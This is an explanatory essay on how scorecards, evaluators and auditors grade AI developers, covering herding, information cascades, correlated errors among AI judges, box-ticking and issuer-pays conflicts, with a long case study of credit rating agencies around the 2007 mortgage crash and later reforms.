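# When a few bodies grade AI developers: herding, box-ticking and conflicts of interest

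## Who grades AI developers, and how separate judgments can become one

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicly describe how they test their models and what they do to prevent harm. Few outsiders can check these descriptions, so people who need to judge how careful a company is tend to turn to a *grader*, meaning any outside body whose published judgment of a developer others rely on. Scorecard publishers, evaluators and auditors do most of the grading.

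A *scorecard* is a published set of grades that compares developers on listed indicators, such as whether a company has a written plan for dangerous capabilities. Its makers usually work from public documents and from surveys that the companies fill in. The AI Safety Index is a prominent example. Scorecards suit journalists, policymakers and investors who want to compare companies at a glance, but they miss what companies don't disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

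An *evaluator* is a body that tests AI models, often before release and with access the developer grants. Examples are METR, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers use the results. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. Outside findings also appear in system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's behaviour and risks. Evaluators usually get access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

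An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It is modelled on the financial audit, in which an accountant examines a company's books and gives the public an opinion on them. Businesses, government agencies and insurers could all use these opinions, and some legislatures have begun to require them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current work at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so the case for more auditing comes partly from people whose employers might provide it.

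Few bodies grade AI developers because the work is expensive, needs scarce expertise and, for anything beyond public documents, requires the developer's cooperation. Customers also have little reason to repeat it, since a shared assessment spares a hospital or a ministry the expense of investigating a model itself. But when they all rely on the same grader, a mistake by that grader misleads all of them at once. *Regulatory reliance*, in which a law or rule gives a private grade legal effect, can raise the stakes further, because people must then act on the grade whether or not they trust it. Several US bills would take this approach by creating *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers.

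### Three reasons for agreement

If three graders all give a developer a B, the comforting explanation is that the developer deserves it. Competent people who look at the same thing should reach similar conclusions, and graders who never agreed would be worthless.

Graders who don't copy one another may also agree, and make the same mistakes, because they read the same material (*common evidence*). Suppose a company's safety report describes a filter that does not work. Every scorecard that credits the filter will be wrong in the same direction, even if its makers have never seen another scorecard.

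The remaining possibility is *herding*, in which a grader moves its judgment toward those of other graders instead of reporting what its own evidence shows. Economists have studied herding most closely among investors. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others did, but changes her mind when she learns that they stayed out. They distinguish this from "spurious herding", as when interest rates jump and everyone sells shares for the same good reason. An outsider sees the sales but not what each investor would have decided alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma concede that it may be impossible to tell the two apart from data. Devenow and Welch (1996) raise the same difficulty about a rush into popular stocks, which may mean only that many buyers received similar news.

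### Copying because others may know better

Careful, honest people can still herd. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of a hundred people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion favours restaurant A by 51 to 49, and each person also has a private tip, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she follows general opinion and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All hundred end up at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

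*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the mechanism an *information cascade*, a sequence in which each judge rationally ignores its own evidence because earlier judgments outweigh it.

Their model applies easily to graders. Seven graders decide in turn whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. At the start, the safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and each grader's own investigation gives the right answer two times in three. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and each wants only to be right. The first grader follows her own evidence. If the second grader's evidence agrees with her verdict, he repeats it. If it conflicts, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.

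| Evidence of the first two graders | Verdicts they publish | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Both right | 4/9 |
| First right, second wrong | Both right, if the coin favours the first verdict | 1/9 |
| First right, second wrong | Split, if it does not | 1/9 |
| First wrong, second right | Both wrong, if the coin favours the first verdict | 1/9 |
| First wrong, second right | Split, if it does not | 1/9 |
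| Both wrong | Both wrong | 1/9 |

The first two verdicts are thus both right with probability 5/9, both wrong with probability 2/9 and split with probability 2/9. If they split, the third grader is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. If they match, she copies them even when her own evidence points the other way, because the odds still favour the published verdict by 5 to 4. Everyone after her does the same. Wrong and right cascades therefore occur in a ratio of 2 to 5, so a cascade settles on the wrong answer 2 times in 7, or 29% of the time.

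A single grader is wrong 33% of the time, so seven grading in sequence do barely better than one. If all seven had reported their own findings without seeing the others', the majority would have been wrong only 17% of the time. The gap is wider when all seven agree. A unanimous verdict is more than 99% likely to be right if the graders worked independently, but only 71% likely if a cascade began after the first two, because the last five verdicts added no information.

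The exact numbers depend on the set-up. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey, assumes that a judge whose evidence conflicts with the first verdict follows the evidence instead of tossing a coin. The second verdict then always carries information, and the chance of a wrong cascade becomes 1 in 5. Under either rule, two favourable findings followed by two unfavourable ones produce a favourable cascade, while the reverse order produces an unfavourable one.

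Because a cascade rests on very little information, a modest piece of public news can overturn it. In the simple model, graders avoid cascades altogether if they publish their evidence along with their verdicts, since later graders can then combine everything that earlier ones found. Finer grades also help, because a score on a continuous scale can show that a grader was nearly persuaded the other way, which a pass-or-fail verdict cannot. According to the survey, however, adding one more grade is not always an improvement, because judges may settle too early on an attractive middle option.

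People also copy less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments and found that the average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. To maximise her earnings, she would have had to switch at anything above even odds. The third grader in the example above faces odds of 5 to 4, so if she behaved like the average player, she would stick to her own evidence and the cascade would not start with her. Sticking to her own signal in such cases lowers a player's earnings but gives later players better information.

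### Copying to protect a reputation

Professional graders have a reputation for competence to protect, which participants in laboratory experiments usually do not. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about how the labour market sees them may mimic other managers and ignore substantial private information, because a mistake damages their reputation less when others make it too.

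In their model some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers. Able managers all receive the same informative signal, while the rest receive noise. Two able managers therefore never contradict each other, and a disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is not able. To illustrate the effect with graders in place of managers, suppose that half of all graders are able, that the able ones' evidence is right 80% of the time, and that the others' evidence is right half the time. A reader assumes that each of two verdicts reflects the grader's own evidence, and later learns the truth. If both graders were wrong, the reader should put the chance that the second is able at 46%. If only the second was wrong, the chance falls to 13%. Even when the second grader is right, the chance is lower if it disagreed with the first (53%) than if it agreed (65%).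 A second grader whose evidence conflicts with the first verdict therefore protects its reputation better by hiding that evidence and agreeing.

*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that, outside a special case, herding can arise in the same model even when everyone's signals are independent, so the assumption that able graders see the same thing is unnecessary. Able graders are right more often, so a grader who wants to look able tries to back the verdict most likely to prove true, and the first grader's verdict has already shifted those odds. Sharing the blame for a common error therefore adds to the pressure to herd but is not its only cause.

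Graders have a further reason to agree when the thing they grade is opaque. Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, summarise the argument for agencies that rate complex securities. If all the agencies rate a security highly and it fails, investors cannot easily tell whether the agencies inflated their ratings or were caught out by an unforeseeable shock. An agency that missed a risk its rivals caught has no such excuse. AI safety practices are at least as hard for outsiders to inspect, so the incentive should carry over to AI graders, although the argument alone does not show that any of them has acted on it.

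To demonstrate reputational herding, a researcher needs an event that changes the incentive to copy but not the evidence. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* uses awards for stock analysts as that event, comparing winners with runners-up of similar ability. An award changes an analyst's standing without changing the companies she covers, and the paper's model predicts that high standing makes herding less likely. A comparison like this is hard to make with only a handful of AI graders, each publishing a few times a year.

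### How many judges a panel is worth

Whatever makes graders err together, the effect on their combined value has a simple measure. Take *n* graders whose errors have an average correlation of *r*. A value of 0 means that one grader's mistake gives no hint of another's, and a value of 1 means that they go wrong on exactly the same cases. The effective number of independent graders is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

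Averaging *n* independent errors of equal size cuts the variance by a factor of *n*. When the errors are correlated, averaging cuts the variance only by the factor in the formula. Seven graders with *r* = 0.5 are therefore worth 7/4, or 1.75, independent ones. Recruiting more of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had established the general point that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

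Recent measurements of *r* come from AI models that grade text or other models' answers, where researchers can compare thousands of verdicts with a trusted answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. On the 319 questions where all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the majority view is an imperfect standard for subtle questions of language. But Kohli found a similar effective number on three other datasets.

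*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Better judges did not have more independent errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, but their remaining errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. No model was shown another's verdict, so the correlation reflects similar blind spots rather than copying. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models, at 91.5% against 93.3%, which is a reason not to add graders merely because they are different.

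Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula describes how precisely a panel's average error rate can be known, not how often the majority will be right. It also reduces the pattern of shared mistakes to one average, which can hide a small group of judges that fail together.

The larger difficulty for AI safety is that *r* concerns errors, so it can't be determined from agreement alone. On yes-or-no questions, two graders who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on about 90% of cases. Two graders who are each right only two-thirds of the time, with errors correlated at 0.79, agree just as often. Telling these pairs apart requires the right answers for at least a sample of cases. Nobody has those answers for whether a developer's safeguards would hold against a determined attacker, and learning them from a serious failure would be harmful.

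### Lists and fees

Independent graders can still mislead if they all measure something that developers have learned to produce. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A published safety plan may be a fair sign of a careful company before anyone grades it, because careful companies are the ones that bother to write such plans. Once the plan earns points, a careless company can write one too, which is usually much easier than becoming careful. The result is *box-ticking*, which means meeting the listed items of a standard without reducing the risk the standard is about. A list does no harm where the item itself reduces the risk, as a working lock does, but the danger grows as the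 link between the item and the risk becomes less direct. Having few graders makes box-ticking worse, since a developer has fewer lists to study. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to set their own measures and guard them against gaming.

Fees can also bias grades. Under *issuer-pays*, also called auditee-pays when applied to AI developers, the party being graded chooses and pays the grader. This is practical because the developer has both the money and the information. But a grader who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, and the people leniency would harm are not its customers. The arrangement also permits *rating shopping*, in which a developer seeks several judgments and publishes or buys only the most favourable. In the market for mortgage securities, as Lugo and colleagues describe it, an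 issuer could see a provisional rating, pay a fee to refuse it and try another agency. Shopping misleads the public even if every grader is honest. If graders are right two times in three and err independently, a developer with inadequate safeguards who quietly asks three of them has a 70% chance of getting at least one favourable verdict to publish. Independent errors protect readers who see every verdict, but they help a developer that chooses which verdicts readers see. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent shopping, disclosure of financial ties and a search for other ways to pay graders. A grader that takes no fee may still need the developer's permission to access the model.

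## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before and after the 2007 crash

Credit rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and are normally paid by the issuers of the debt they rate. At the time of the crash, three agencies, Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, had more than 90% of the market. They had given AAA, their highest rating, to thousands of securities that banks built out of American home loans, and they cut many of those ratings sharply within two years. Researchers can study the downgrades closely because the agencies kept dated records of every rating change and, for some deals, of the assumptions they used in their models.

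### How home loans became AAA securities

A bank collected many mortgages and transferred them to a company that existed only to hold them. The company sold securities to investors and paid those investors out of the homeowners' repayments.

The securities came in *tranches*, classes that absorb losses in a fixed order. A $100 million pool of mortgages might have a senior tranche of $80 million, a mezzanine (middle) tranche of $15 million and a junior tranche of $5 million. If mortgages worth $8 million fail and the lender recovers nothing, the junior investors lose everything and the mezzanine investors lose $3 million. The senior investors lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. A pool of risky loans can therefore produce a large security that looks very safe. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, put the usual AAA share of a deal at 70% to 85%.

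Whether the senior tranche deserves its AAA rating depends heavily on whether the mortgages fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than 20 of the 100 fail is less than one in 1,000. Now suppose each mortgage has a 5% chance of failing in a normal housing market and a 30% chance in a bad one, and the market is bad one time in five. The average chance is still 10%, but more than 20 mortgages fail about one time in five. An agency that underestimates this correlation will give a AAA rating to a tranche that is far too big.

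Banks often repackaged these securities into *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), which have the same structure but can pool bonds, company loans or tranches of earlier deals. A bank could pool BBB-rated mezzanine tranches, eight steps below AAA, from many mortgage deals and issue new securities that were mostly rated AAA. This repackaging made the ratings even more sensitive to mistakes about correlation.

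To get a rating, the bank took its proposed deal to one or more agencies, and each gave a preliminary rating, known as a shadow rating. If the bank disliked it, the bank could change the tranche sizes or the assets in the pool and ask again. A company can't change its business so easily to get a better rating on its ordinary bonds. The bank could also argue with the analysts, or pay a small fee for refusing the rating and go to another agency. Griffin and Tang (2009) report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that CDO designers had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable rating before they asked for it. The sale documents typically made a minimum rating from a named agency a condition of the deal. Once the bank accepted a rating and paid, the agency published it and was supposed to monitor the deal and revise the rating if the deal's prospects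 changed.

### The scale of the failure

Using Moody's own database, Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 36,346 tranches that the agency downgraded in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008. Nearly a third had been rated AAA. The count covers all types of structured securities, but 64% of the downgrades involved securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans.

The downgrades were also unusually large. Agencies grade on a scale of about 20 steps, called notches, and the average downgrade of a structured security was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. In 2002, a bad time for American companies, Moody's downgraded about 30% of the corporate bonds it rated, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. Corporate borrowers also paid for their ratings, so the fee alone cannot explain why the ratings of structured securities fell so much further. By February 2009 financial institutions had written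 off $520 billion, including $218 billion on CDOs built from other asset-backed securities, most of them tied to housing.

A second agency's rating would rarely have warned a buyer. Where both S&P and Fitch rated a tranche, they gave it the same initial grade 81% of the time, and the correlations between the three agencies' ratings ranged from 0.96 to 0.98. Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on models that did not allow for a nationwide fall in house prices. Agreement that comes from a shared mistake like this is closer to raters relying on common evidence than to herding.

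Banks also designed deals to suit the models. Moody's scored CDOs on the diversity of their assets, and practitioners cited by Benmelech and Dlugosz say this led managers to buy asset-backed securities from new sectors. The resulting CDOs at first held a mixture of assets that included aircraft leases and mutual fund fees. By 2005 to 2007, securities backed by home loans made up 70% of the pool on average, and much of the rest was CDOs with their own exposure to housing. If the practitioners are right, Moody's diversity score, which was meant to spread risk, helped create a type of CDO that concentrated risk in housing.

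### Shopping by banks and leniency by agencies

A bank could obtain an undeserved AAA in two ways. It could shop among honest agencies for the highest rating, or an agency could relax its standards to keep the bank's business, which researchers call *rating catering*. Making banks disclose every rating they request would expose shopping but would do little about agencies that had all agreed to be lenient.

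Ratings shopping seems to have grown during the boom. When a security has only one rating, it may mean that the bank asked other agencies for ratings and did not like them. In the sample of mortgage securities that Lugo and colleagues assembled, the share with only one rating rose from 4% of those issued in 2001 to 12% of those issued in early 2007, while the share rated by all three agencies fell from 42% to 22%.

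Benmelech and Dlugosz tested whether single ratings were worse, using 30,499 tranches in the pools of 534 CDOs. After allowing for the year of issue and type of security, they found that tranches with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely than others to have been downgraded by January 2008. Among tranches first rated AAA, the gap was nearly 14 points. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt had assumed that companies in different industries had no tendency to fail together. When the agency tightened its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, and 14 of those deals had no rating from another agency.

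However, the result depends on the adjustments. In the raw figures, single-rated tranches had the lowest downgrade rate, at 13%, compared with 22% for those with three ratings. Only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating, so ratings shopping of this simple kind cannot account for most of the failure, as Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledge.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite pattern in 2,790 CDOs of several kinds, not only those built on mortgages. Deals rated by only one of Moody's and S&P had about a third of the odds of a formal default event compared with deals rated by both, after allowing for type, year and initial yield. If agencies hold to their standards, a second rating should mean a safer deal. Investors evidently believed it did, since they demanded an extra 0.05 percentage points of yield on AAA tranches that only one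 of the two agencies had rated. The two studies differ partly because Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the securities inside the pools until January 2008, while Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010. Single-rated deals made up only 11% of the larger sample, so here too the comparison rests on a minority.

The agencies' models provide more direct evidence of leniency. Griffin and colleagues obtained the inputs that Moody's and S&P each used for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the two agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57%. The published grades did not reveal these differences. In the larger sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other almost always did too (96% by value).

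When their models disagreed about how large a AAA tranche could be, the agencies narrowed the gap by departing from those models. When Moody's model supported a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P approved a tranche about 7% larger than its own model justified. When S&P's assumptions about the assets were more generous by the same amount, Moody's added about 3.5%. The two agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had indicated. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker on that deal then brought in another agency and got two AAA ratings.

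This is unusually good evidence of herding because the model's output suggests what an agency would have concluded on its own. Larger adjustments to that output predicted worse downgrades. If analysts usually had sound reasons for overruling the model, the adjusted deals should have held up at least as well as the rest. After the crash, S&P also cut its grades further than Moody's did on deals whose assets S&P had originally considered riskier, and Moody's cut further on deals whose assets it had considered riskier. The measurements are imperfect because they come from the first monitoring reports, sometimes months after the sale, and because Griffin and colleagues had to reconstruct the results of Moody's model from its published method.

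Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often approved larger AAA tranches than its main model supported, and that these additions grew over time. The paper's 2009 draft put the average addition at 12.1 percentage points of the deal. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches, it supported 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the top fifth, the agency added essentially nothing. Neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained the pattern. The draft estimated that the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards.

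### Who followed whom after the crash

Once the crash began, the agencies had to correct thousands of ratings, and Lugo and colleagues tested for herding by studying the order of the corrections. Their sample contained 9,242 tranches from 1,898 deals backed by American home equity loans. All were issued before June 2007, and by July 2011 at least one of the three agencies had downgraded each tranche or warned of a downgrade.

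The test relies on differences in reputation. Lugo and colleagues treat Fitch as the weakest of the three because it had about 15% of the market against roughly 40% for each rival, and because share prices and the cost of insuring debt reacted less to its downgrades. If agencies copy those with better reputations, three predictions follow:

- A downgrade by Moody's or S&P should affect the timing of the other's downgrades more than one by Fitch does.
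- Moody's and S&P should move towards each other's grades more than towards Fitch's.
- Fitch should respond to its two rivals more than they respond to Fitch.

Lugo and colleagues measured the responses with hazard models, which medical researchers use to study survival times. For every day after 1 June 2007, the models estimate the rate at which an agency downgrades tranches it has not yet downgraded, and how much that rate rises after a rival's downgrade. The models adjust for the tranche's original grade, its year of issue, the borrowers' credit scores and the cushion against losses, which they update every month. The table shows how much each agency's downgrade rate rose after a downgrade by each rival.

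| Agency responding | After Moody's | After S&P | After Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | +141% | +21% |
| S&P | +145% | – | +68% |
| Fitch | +59% | +64% | – |

The first prediction clearly holds. A downgrade by S&P more than doubled the rate at which Moody's acted, while a downgrade by Fitch raised it by only 21%. The third prediction holds between Fitch and Moody's, because Moody's affected Fitch more than Fitch affected Moody's (59% against 21%). It does not hold between Fitch and S&P, whose effects on each other were about equal. In models that consider one rival at a time, however, S&P affected Fitch more than Fitch affected S&P (77% against 51%), and the difference widens if formal warnings are counted as well as downgrades.

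To test the second prediction, Lugo and colleagues looked at tranches on which the agencies had disagreed before the crash. Moody's acted more than 60% faster when S&P had given the lower grade, although such cases were rare, and S&P acted about 10% faster when Moody's had. A lower grade from Fitch had no measurable effect on how fast either acted, but Fitch acted 32% faster when Moody's had given the lower grade. By July 2011, Fitch was more likely to agree with each of the other two agencies if it had initially given the higher grade, by 8 to 13 percentage points for Moody's and 13 to 23 points for S&P.

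Fitch usually downgraded securities first, but the other agencies influenced it more than it influenced them. Its median first downgrade came 335 days after the start of June 2007, compared with 466 for S&P and 518 for Moody's. When Fitch and S&P had both rated a tranche, Fitch downgraded it first 64% of the time and S&P 22%; the rest were ties.

Shared evidence, such as figures on missed mortgage payments, could partly explain why the agencies' downgrades followed one another. Lugo and colleagues reply that it cannot explain why Moody's responded so much more to a downgrade by S&P than to one by Fitch. Shared information could explain that difference if Moody's and S&P learned bad news before Fitch did, but then they should have downgraded first, and usually they did not.

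That reply addresses differences in speed, but not the possibility that Moody's and S&P had methods more similar to each other's than to Fitch's. Before the crash they gave identical grades to 75% of the tranches they both rated, whereas each matched Fitch on only about 20%. Two agencies with similar methods would react to the same news at about the same time, and a third with a different method might react earlier. The hazard models cannot rule this out because they do not include the agencies' internal assessments.

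The design also cannot show why an agency copied. The agency might have feared for its reputation, or reasonably thought that a respected rival knew something, particularly when it had too many securities to review at once. Both motives predict a stronger response to the more respected agency. Copying was not necessarily harmful here, because the old grades were much too high and an agency that followed a rival's downgrade probably became more accurate.

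Chen, Matousek and colleagues (2019), in *Do rating agencies exhibit herding behaviour?*, studied the same three agencies' ratings of 35 national governments. They tested whether a change by one agency predicted a similar change by another the following month, after allowing for the second agency's own previous change. When all countries were pooled, each agency seemed to follow the other two. The results were less consistent for individual countries, where one agency followed the other in 16 of 23 countries for Moody's and S&P, 14 of 28 for Fitch and S&P, and 8 of 24 for Fitch and Moody's. Of the 150 country-level tests, 43 showed an agency following another, when chance alone would produce seven or eight.

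S&P led most often, which is consistent with the mortgage results. But Fitch led in more countries than Moody's, which doesn't fit well with the theory that agencies copy those with better reputations, unless Fitch had a better reputation for rating governments than its market share suggests.

The agencies' reliance on the same evidence is at least as serious a problem for this test. Ratings of governments depend largely on public economic statistics, so an agency that reads them a month late will look like a follower. Chen and colleagues tried to identify deliberate copying by checking whether agencies followed each other more closely after May 2007, when they came under scrutiny and had more to fear from standing out. After that date, Moody's followed S&P significantly more closely in six countries and significantly less closely in five. The crisis also gave all the agencies more bad news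 to react to, so even a consistent increase would have been hard to interpret.

### Rules that required ratings

US regulators began relying on credit ratings in the 1930s. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred them from buying securities that were "speculative" according to recognised rating manuals. The opinions of the manuals' publishers therefore legally limited what these banks could own. Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules.

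In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of the bonds they owned. To stop brokers from turning to a new agency that would rate everything AAA, the SEC counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a status it gave to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. This also gave the established agencies an advantage that a newcomer could not earn through accuracy alone.

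Benmelech and Dlugosz describe how, by the time of the mortgage boom, ratings helped determine how much capital banks, insurers and brokers needed and what pension funds could buy. An investor limited to investment-grade securities (BBB or better) could not buy a risky company loan rated B, but could buy the AAA tranche of a CDO whose pool contained only such loans.

These rules supported demand for ratings whether or not the ratings were accurate. A bank that privately doubted a AAA grade could still use it to hold less capital against the security. CDO tranches also paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating, which suggests that buyers thought the tranches were riskier. Rules based on the rating alone treated the two as equally safe, so regulated investors had a reason to choose the riskier of two securities with the same grade. And since many buyers needed the grade,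 a bank selling a security would pay for a rating even if investors learned nothing new from it.

Regulation explains only part of the demand. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that rules such as those for money market funds accepted any of the three highest rating categories, yet banks produced very little AA+ and AA debt compared with AAA. They suggest that investors may have thought of securities as either AAA or not. They also give little weight to Basel II, the international agreement that tied banks' capital more closely to ratings, because American banks still did not have to apply it by mid-2008.

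### Reputation as a defence

The agencies replied that inflating ratings would be bad business, because a rating sells only if investors believe it. An agency that sacrificed its reputation for one fee, they argued, would destroy its most valuable asset. Some evidence supports this defence. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether conflicts of interest influenced changes in corporate bond ratings and concluded that concern for reputation dominated. The modest size of corporate downgrades in 2002 also suggests that charging issuers for ratings does not always make the ratings unreliable.

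*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models when concern for reputation should fail to keep ratings honest. An agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the future business it would lose if investors caught it inflating. Some investors take ratings at face value, and the issuer can refuse a rating it dislikes. As a rough illustration, if the fee is $500,000, about the going rate for a large CDO, and exposure would cost the agency $20 million, inflating one rating pays if the chance of exposure is below 2.5%. If refusing to inflate it would also lose the agency the issuer's next nine deals, $5 million in fees is at stake, and inflating all ten ratings pays if the chance of exposure is below 25%.

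In the model, ratings are most inflated when more investors are trusting and during booms, when few securities fail and bad ratings are therefore less likely to come to light. Competition can increase the inflation, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance at a favourable grade. Mortgage securities fitted these conditions well. A few large banks each brought many deals, and the boom delayed evidence that the ratings were wrong. Griffin and colleagues cite research showing that large issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse, although buyers had demanded higher yields from these issuers and so were at least partly aware of the risk.

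The agencies also argued that the crash had surprised them. In October 2008 Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening, and pointed out that an SEC examination had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang agree that the direct evidence of misconduct was thin: a few embarrassing messages among more than two million emails. But they also found that the deals for which the agency had overruled its model most generously did worse than the others. An unforeseen collapse in house prices might have ruined every deal whose model ignored the possibility, but it doesn't easily explain that difference.

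## Credit rating since the reforms: more agencies and new rules

After the crash, many critics argued that Moody's, S&P and Fitch had grown careless because they faced so little competition. Congress had already acted on a similar view in 2006, when the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act created a formal process for official recognition. Until then the SEC had never defined what an agency must do to qualify. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the SEC's earlier approach as "we know it when we see it", and reports that the SEC added only four agencies to the original three between 1975 and 2000. By March 2024 ten agencies were officially recognized.

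### Where smaller agencies have gained ground

The newcomers have barely changed the large agencies' market share. Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012) put the three agencies' share of all ratings at 96%. They still earned 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service in 2024. In March 2026 Egan-Jones, one of the small agencies, quoted an SEC annual report in which S&P had issued 50% of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's 31.7%. American competition authorities add up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and call a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. The squares of S&P's and Moody's shares alone add up to about 3,500.

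Such totals change slowly because they include ratings of bonds sold many years ago. Suppose an agency has 2% of outstanding ratings, and new bonds replace a tenth of the outstanding bonds each year. If the agency wins 30% of the new ratings, its share of the total rises to only 4.8% after a year.

Competition among agencies has grown most for new structured deals, the market where ratings failed worst in 2007. In 2012 the three large agencies had 91% of the ratings of asset-backed securities. *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which entered the business in 2010, ranked first for mortgage-backed securities in 2025. Fitch narrowly beat S&P in other asset-backed securities.

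The market for rating corporate bonds has hardly changed. In *Finishing What Congress Started*, Sibthorpe looked at 5,588 investment-grade American bonds at the end of 2024, leaving out utilities and financial companies. Moody's had rated 98.6% of them and S&P 94.3%. Sibthorpe is an executive at Morningstar DBRS, a smaller rival that would gain from reform, but the paper's explanation is plausible. A bank that sells structured securities can easily change agencies from one deal to the next. A company that sells ordinary bonds needs ratings from agencies its buyers recognise, and many pension and mutual funds name only the largest ones in their investment rules. S&P also owns a family of bond indices, iBoxx, that doesn't use the smaller agencies' ratings.

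These barriers keep out newcomers who might do better work. They also protect the large agencies from pressure to be lenient, because a company that dislikes its Moody's rating can't easily do without one.

### What happened to ratings as Fitch grew

Fitch's rise in the corporate bond market before the crash gave researchers a chance to test whether competition improves ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006 to calculate Fitch's share of the ratings in each industry. Fitch's share in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the first and second halves of the study period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. These differences allowed Becker and Milbourn to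 test whether ratings by Moody's and S&P changed more in industries where Fitch gained more share, after allowing for national trends and lasting differences between industries.

Those ratings became more generous. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, S&P's ratings of companies rose by an average of 0.19 notches, equivalent to one company in five moving up a notch. In a comparison of the same companies over time, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, which both Moody's and S&P rated, it was one in 17. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

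The ratings also became less informative. The link between a bond's rating and its yield was a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large market share (the 75th percentile) than in those where it had a small one (the 25th). Becker and Milbourn also checked which companies defaulted within three years. In one version of this test, where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P had rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default as other companies, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

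Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects to share future business with a rival has less to lose if investors stop trusting it. In the earlier illustration, inflating one rating was profitable if the chance of exposure was below 2.5%. If a new rival halves the business at stake, the threshold rises to 5%.

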